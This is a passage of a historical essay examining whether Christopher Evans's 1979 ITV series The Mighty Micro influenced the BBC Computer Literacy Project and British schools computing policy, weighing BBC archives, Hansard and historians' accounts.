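Johnston's charge fits Evans only in part. Evans expected a great deal of computers, but he did not tell readers that mass unemployment was inevitable, and his critics on the left disliked him because he was so cheerful. Johnston's list of offenders included the *Daily Mail*, the MP Clement Freud and ASTMS, but not Evans, even though his series had finished only about six months earlier.

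The charge could also apply less directly. Johnston thought fear of unemployment was closely tied to exaggerated ideas of what computers could do. Avebury had accepted Evans's account of what they could do, and he expected a job famine. Nobody knows how many ordinary viewers reacted the same way.

### Sherman on every side

Because Sherman was involved throughout the debate, it is hard to isolate the effect of Evans's series. Besides writing *The Collapse of Work* with Jenkins, he spoke after Goldwyn's film, in Evans's last programme and in the BBC series *The Silicon Factor*. The research officer who sent Spens the ASTMS paper was either Sherman or somebody in his research department.

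A viewer who came away from *The Mighty Micro* worried about unemployment may therefore have been influenced more by Sherman than by Evans, and may have heard Sherman say similar things on the BBC. Separating the two influences would have required surveying viewers before and after the ITV series, ideally including people who had missed the other programmes.

### Ultra-intelligent machines

The debate about jobs made little use of Evans's most ambitious idea, the ultra-intelligent machine. Avebury mentioned such machines only as competitors for professional jobs, and did not discuss what it would mean to live alongside something cleverer than people. Webster and Robins criticised Evans's claims about leisure, information and social change, which bore directly on their argument about corporate power.

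Others thought that computers would never get that far. In May 1979 the Conservative pamphlet, as reproduced in Computer Weekly, said that a chip "can never be capable of creative leaps" and that people could never leave real decisions to a machine. On that view, chips might replace clerks but not managers or judges.

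## What broadcasters' records and later accounts say about computer literacy

The largest claim made for Evans's influence is Olewicz's, from 2021, that the ITV series "led to the creation and launch of the BBC Computer Literacy Project". The project began in January 1982 and included television programmes, courses, books and a BBC computer. The BBC's records do not support Olewicz's claim. BBC staff were discussing microelectronics in 1978, and they had filmed Evans for their own series before ITV showed the first programme of his. The ITV series could still have helped persuade the BBC to mount a full campaign, because the BBC seems to have decided to do so in 1980.

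### Olewicz's claim and others like it

Olewicz gives no source for his statement. He adds that Evans's concerns prompted questions in Parliament, but MPs had been asking such questions since May 1978, soon after Goldwyn's film and more than a year before Evans's series. He may have credited Evans with some of the effects of Goldwyn's film.

The Computer History Museum's *The BBC Micro* also introduces the project through Evans and his ITV series. A reader commenting on Hackaday's *Remembering The BBC Computer Literacy Project* (2026) went further and called the project the work of a government that panicked in 1979 after the series exposed how far Britain had fallen behind. The comment shows that at least one person still remembers the series as the project's origin, but it is poor evidence of what happened, since the government had committed £150 million to microelectronics before Evans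 appeared on ITV.

### How the BBC came to the subject

The project began in the BBC's Continuing Education Television department, which Sheila Innes ran. Its executive producer, John Radcliffe, and its editor, David Allen, discussed its origins in an interview for the BBC (2018). According to the interview summary, Goldwyn's film led to much discussion in the department in 1978. The Manpower Services Commission, the public body responsible for training, then urged broadcasters to make more programmes about the technology. In 1979 the BBC held encouraging meetings with the government's education and industry departments.

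Innes also gave an interview to the BBC (2018) that month. She too remembered the commission's money, along with worries about lost jobs and Britain's competitiveness. Asked what triggered the project, she recalled a drink with Allen in the BBC Club. Allen's lecture at the National Museum of Computing, the BBC's *The Backstory* (2013), also started from Goldwyn's film. Evans does not appear in the summaries of the lecture or either interview.

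All three were looking back more than thirty years, and BBC staff had a reason to credit a BBC film. Radcliffe and Allen also repeated the unconfirmed story that the Cabinet watched the film.

However, a bulletin of 16 June (BBC, 1981) supports their general account. It presents the project as part of a long-term commitment to public information about microelectronics, and lists the department's earlier series, *The Silicon Factor*, and another for businesses, *Managing the Micro*. The bulletin doesn't mention Evans or ITV, but this omission is weak evidence, since broadcasters seldom advertise a rival's programme as their inspiration.

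The best support for Olewicz is Blyth's *The legacy of BBC Micro*, a 2012 report for the innovation foundation Nesta. Blyth worked from the BBC's written archives and interviewed many of the people involved. She names *The Mighty Micro* and Goldwyn's film as programmes that made the BBC aware of concerns about microprocessors and employment. The BBC's education officers and its advisory council on continuing education were also telling it to act, so the series was one of several pressures in her account. She does not claim that the series led to the project, and she cites no memo or interview for its effect on BBC staff.

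Blyth dates the BBC's research to early 1980, when Innes sent Allen and his colleague Robert Albury to "go and see if there is anything in this microelectronics business". This date must be wrong, because the BBC broadcast the first results on 19 March 1980, and they included an interview with Evans, who had died the previous October. Blyth's date would have supported Olewicz's account by placing the start of the research just after the ITV series ended.

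### Evans in *The Silicon Factor*

The Manpower Services Commission gave £10,000 for Allen and Albury to visit America, Japan and five European countries. They used the research for *The Silicon Factor* (1980), three BBC2 programmes with the reporter Bernard Falk. According to the archive's summary of the series, Allen produced the first programme, "So What's It All About?", and Evans appears in it three times.

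Near the start, Evans predicts profound changes, as do the chief scientist of Lucas Industries and Barrie Sherman of ASTMS. After a long sequence on how a Southampton factory makes chips, Evans returns to say that computers will become very cheap, very reliable, more powerful and ubiquitous. The programme concludes that chips will profoundly affect predictable, repetitive work, destroying some jobs and creating opportunities. Evans then says that people may be entering a world of "benevolent slavery".

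That phrase comes from the archive's summary, so his exact words may have been different. He could have meant that machines would be people's slaves, which would fit his hopes for an end to drudgery. Or he could have meant that people would live comfortably under the control of machines, which would be much darker than the generally cheerful tone of his series.

The three clips take up less than three minutes of a programme nearly forty minutes long, and Evans shares at least one of them with other speakers. But they are the only direct link found so far between him and the Computer Literacy Project. They show that the project's future editor knew of Evans and thought him worth hearing at both the beginning and the end of the programme.

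Allen's team may have chosen Evans because they had read the book, or because they knew him from his radio broadcasts and his work at the National Physical Laboratory. The ITV series cannot have been the reason, because it had not yet aired. Evans may also have influenced Allen in conversation, but neither man seems to have left an account of one.

### From a report to a campaign

Allen and Albury also wrote a report, *Microelectronics*, which went to every MP. Blyth says the BBC distributed it in August 1980. The BBC's *Computer Literacy Project Timeline* lists a Manpower Services Commission report well before the first broadcast of *The Silicon Factor*, so the two men may have finished *Microelectronics* some months before it reached MPs.

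They argued that Britain had to change its forms of employment and its attitudes to work. They also wanted computing lessons for children, vocational training in colleges and courses for the professions, so that computer literacy would have advocates at every level of society. Allen had interviewed Evans and Sherman, who both thought attitudes to work had to change, but by 1980 he could have heard the same from many other people.

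According to Blyth, this report led the department to decide on a computer literacy project. The BBC dates its discussions about what to do to around the beginning of 1980. Evans's series had finished in December, so the people in those discussions could well have watched it. If the series affected the project, it probably did so at this point, when the research was largely complete and the BBC had to decide how much to spend acting on it.

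Radcliffe and Roberts Salkeld, a BBC education officer, described the planning in a booklet of about fifty pages. The Centre for Computing History's *Towards Computer Literacy* dates it to December 1983. Olewicz cites neither the booklet nor *Microelectronics*, though an acknowledgement of Evans in either would greatly strengthen his case.

The form of the campaign came from an adult literacy scheme that the same department had run in the 1970s around *On the Move*, a television series with the actor Bob Hoskins. By the BBC's count, that scheme had provided reading courses for two million people. The department had learned to use television to get people interested and then direct them to books, local classes and advice services. It now planned to do the same for computing.

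Viewers needed a computer to practise on. The programming language BASIC was fairly easy to learn, but each manufacturer had its own version. The BBC asked British firms to adopt a common version, but they refused unless somebody else paid for the new chips. Newbury Laboratories, which was partly state-owned, agreed to build a machine but had produced nothing workable by the end of 1980.

The BBC then invited seven companies to bid. Acorn, a small Cambridge firm, had less than a week to produce a prototype. According to Blyth, the engineers worked for three days and two nights and had the machine running by seven in the morning, three hours before the BBC was due to arrive.

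### What the campaign achieved

*The Computer Programme*, the first main series, began on 11 January 1982. Late-night audiences for the BBC's computing programmes ranged from 500,000 to 1.2 million, and the television series reached 16 per cent of adults, according to Blyth. By November, the project's referral service had handled 120,000 enquiries.

The BBC's later history is much less reliable about sales, and its figure for 1983 is about ten times too high. It lists more than two million BBC Micros sold among the project's results by that year. But in the BBC's archives Blyth found a figure of 200,000 despatched by late November 1983, and plans to celebrate the 500,000th machine in January 1986. Innes also remembered two million, but gave no date.

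According to the same history, 160,000 people took *30 Hour BASIC*, a programming course from the National Extension College. The college enrolled 4,954 students between 1981 and 1983, but it had sold 120,000 copies of the course book by the summer of 1983, and more than 200 other colleges based classes on it. The larger total probably includes people who only bought the book. Since the BBC could be this wrong about figures in its own files, its recollections of who inspired the project also need checking against documents.

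Blyth's count of computer courses in *Floodlight*, the guide to part-time classes in inner London, is a rough measure of public demand. The guide listed 100 courses in 1978–79 and only 106 in 1981–82, two years after Evans's series. It listed 241 in 1983–84, after the BBC's campaign had begun, and 299 a year later. Colleges needed teachers and affordable machines before they could add classes, so some ITV viewers may have wanted lessons they could not get. But there is no sign that Evans's series had an effect on adult education comparable to the BBC's.

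### Computers in schools

The government's plans for schools also began before the book. Hansard (1978) records that the education secretary was one of the three ministers behind the joint paper of December 1978. TPEA traces the idea of a national schools programme to a consultation document of 6 March 1979, when Labour was still in office.

The Conservatives reconsidered the idea after the May election. On 21 June, the junior education minister Rhodes Boyson said that a programme to promote awareness of microelectronics in schools and colleges was "under consideration" (Hansard, 1979). Eight days later, another minister told MPs that the education secretary was considering what the technology meant for the whole education service (Hansard, 1979). *Careers*, a notice of the Council for Educational Technology's annual report, records that in July the council repeated its view that a national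 programme was necessary.

On 4 March, the education minister Neil Macfarlane announced £9 million for England, Wales and Northern Ireland (Hansard, 1980). The money funded the Microelectronics Education Programme (MEP), which paid for teacher training and classroom software and eventually had fourteen regional centres. By November, ministers had approved its first 29 projects, at a cost of £1.2 million (Hansard, 1980). They later extended the programme to March 1986, with about £9 million more (Hansard, 1983).

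The proposal was already a year old when Macfarlane made his announcement, less than three months after Evans's series ended. At most, the series could have helped the proposal survive the spending cuts of late 1979. Evidence of that might exist in Margaret Thatcher's office files. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Industrial Policy* lists a record there of her conversation with the education secretary, Mark Carlisle, about the programme's advisory committee.

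The BBC credits Kenneth Baker with setting up the MEP, but he did not become minister for information technology until 1981. That year he launched Micros in Schools, which helped schools buy British computers. Hammond, in a history of computing in British schools, puts the scheme's cost at £16 million and says it was partly meant to start a British computer industry. TPEA's *Primary Interactive Whiteboard project* gives the cost as £15.1 million and the target as all 6,514 secondary schools.

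Under the government's subsidy scheme, secondary schools could choose a Research Machines 380Z or a BBC Micro. In return, they had to send teachers on training courses. The government extended the scheme to primary schools in October 1982. The BBC had designed its project mainly for adults at home, but by 1985, according to a BBC paper that Blyth cites, 80 per cent of schools had adopted the more expensive model of the BBC Micro.

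### Philip Virgo's rival claim

Philip Virgo, who wrote the Conservative pamphlet *Cashing in on the Chips*, described it in an introduction for Computer Weekly as the paper that led to the Micros in Schools scheme, among other things. In May 1979 he had proposed spending £100 million to put at least one British-built microcomputer in every secondary school within three years, with teaching materials and support for staff.

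The proposal soon reached Parliament, where the Labour MP Renée Short used almost exactly Virgo's words to ask for at least one British-built microcomputer in every secondary school within the next three years. Boyson replied on 21 June that providing computers was primarily a matter for local authorities, so ministers had not adopted the idea by then. Two years later Baker's scheme offered much the same thing for roughly £2,400 per secondary school, compared with about £15,000 in Virgo's budget.

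Virgo has a better claim to have influenced Micros in Schools than Evans has to have influenced the Computer Literacy Project. Evans wanted Britain to educate the public quickly, as did almost everyone in the debate, whereas Virgo specified the machine, the schools and the deadline. But Virgo was assessing his own influence decades later, and the policy's close match to his proposal does not prove that the proposal caused it. The Council for Educational Technology had already stressed the importance of microcomputing in schools in 1978, before Virgo published.

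### What historians make of the book

Historians of home computing treat *The Mighty Micro* as typical of its time and make smaller claims about it than Olewicz does. James Sumner's *'Today, Computers Should Interest Everybody'* (2012) takes up the term "millenarian", which David Skinner used in his 1992 doctoral thesis to describe the period's forecasts of vast and imminent change. These included ultra-intelligent machines, automated medical diagnosis and the end of millions of jobs. Sumner calls Evans's book the "key example of this genre", ahead of two books published in 1980, Anthony Hyman's *The Coming of the Chip* and Peter Laurie's *The Micro Revolution*.

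Sumner thinks such books struck a chord because Britain was already worried about its economic decline, and the chip might either finish off the country's industries or give it a chance to replace them. He says this vision "gained some attention in government" and that the BBC's project followed similar lines. He does not say that Evans persuaded anyone in government or at the BBC.

People who wanted to sell computers or teach their use then had to make them seem less alarming. Sumner describes the cover of the BBC's book for its first series, which shows the presenter Chris Serle in an armchair, using a microcomputer to catalogue his photographic slides. The older style had not quite disappeared, and a newspaper advertisement for the BBC Micro in January 1983 still promised fluency in the "language of the future".

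Tom Lean, a historian of British home computing, also cites Evans's book in his account of the cheap machines made by Clive Sinclair's company. Sumner draws on Lean's research to explain why people bought such computers, often at considerable sacrifice. Many had no particular use in mind, only a sense that computers would be "really important" in the future. The company had sold more than 300,000 ZX81s by January 1982, when the BBC's first series began, so many people had already acted on that sense before the BBC offered to teach them about computers.

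Evans had encouraged people to think this way, but so had many others. A report for UNIDO, the United Nations industrial development agency, attributes the rise in awareness over the two years from July 1978 to government training and publicity, substantial media coverage and many books.
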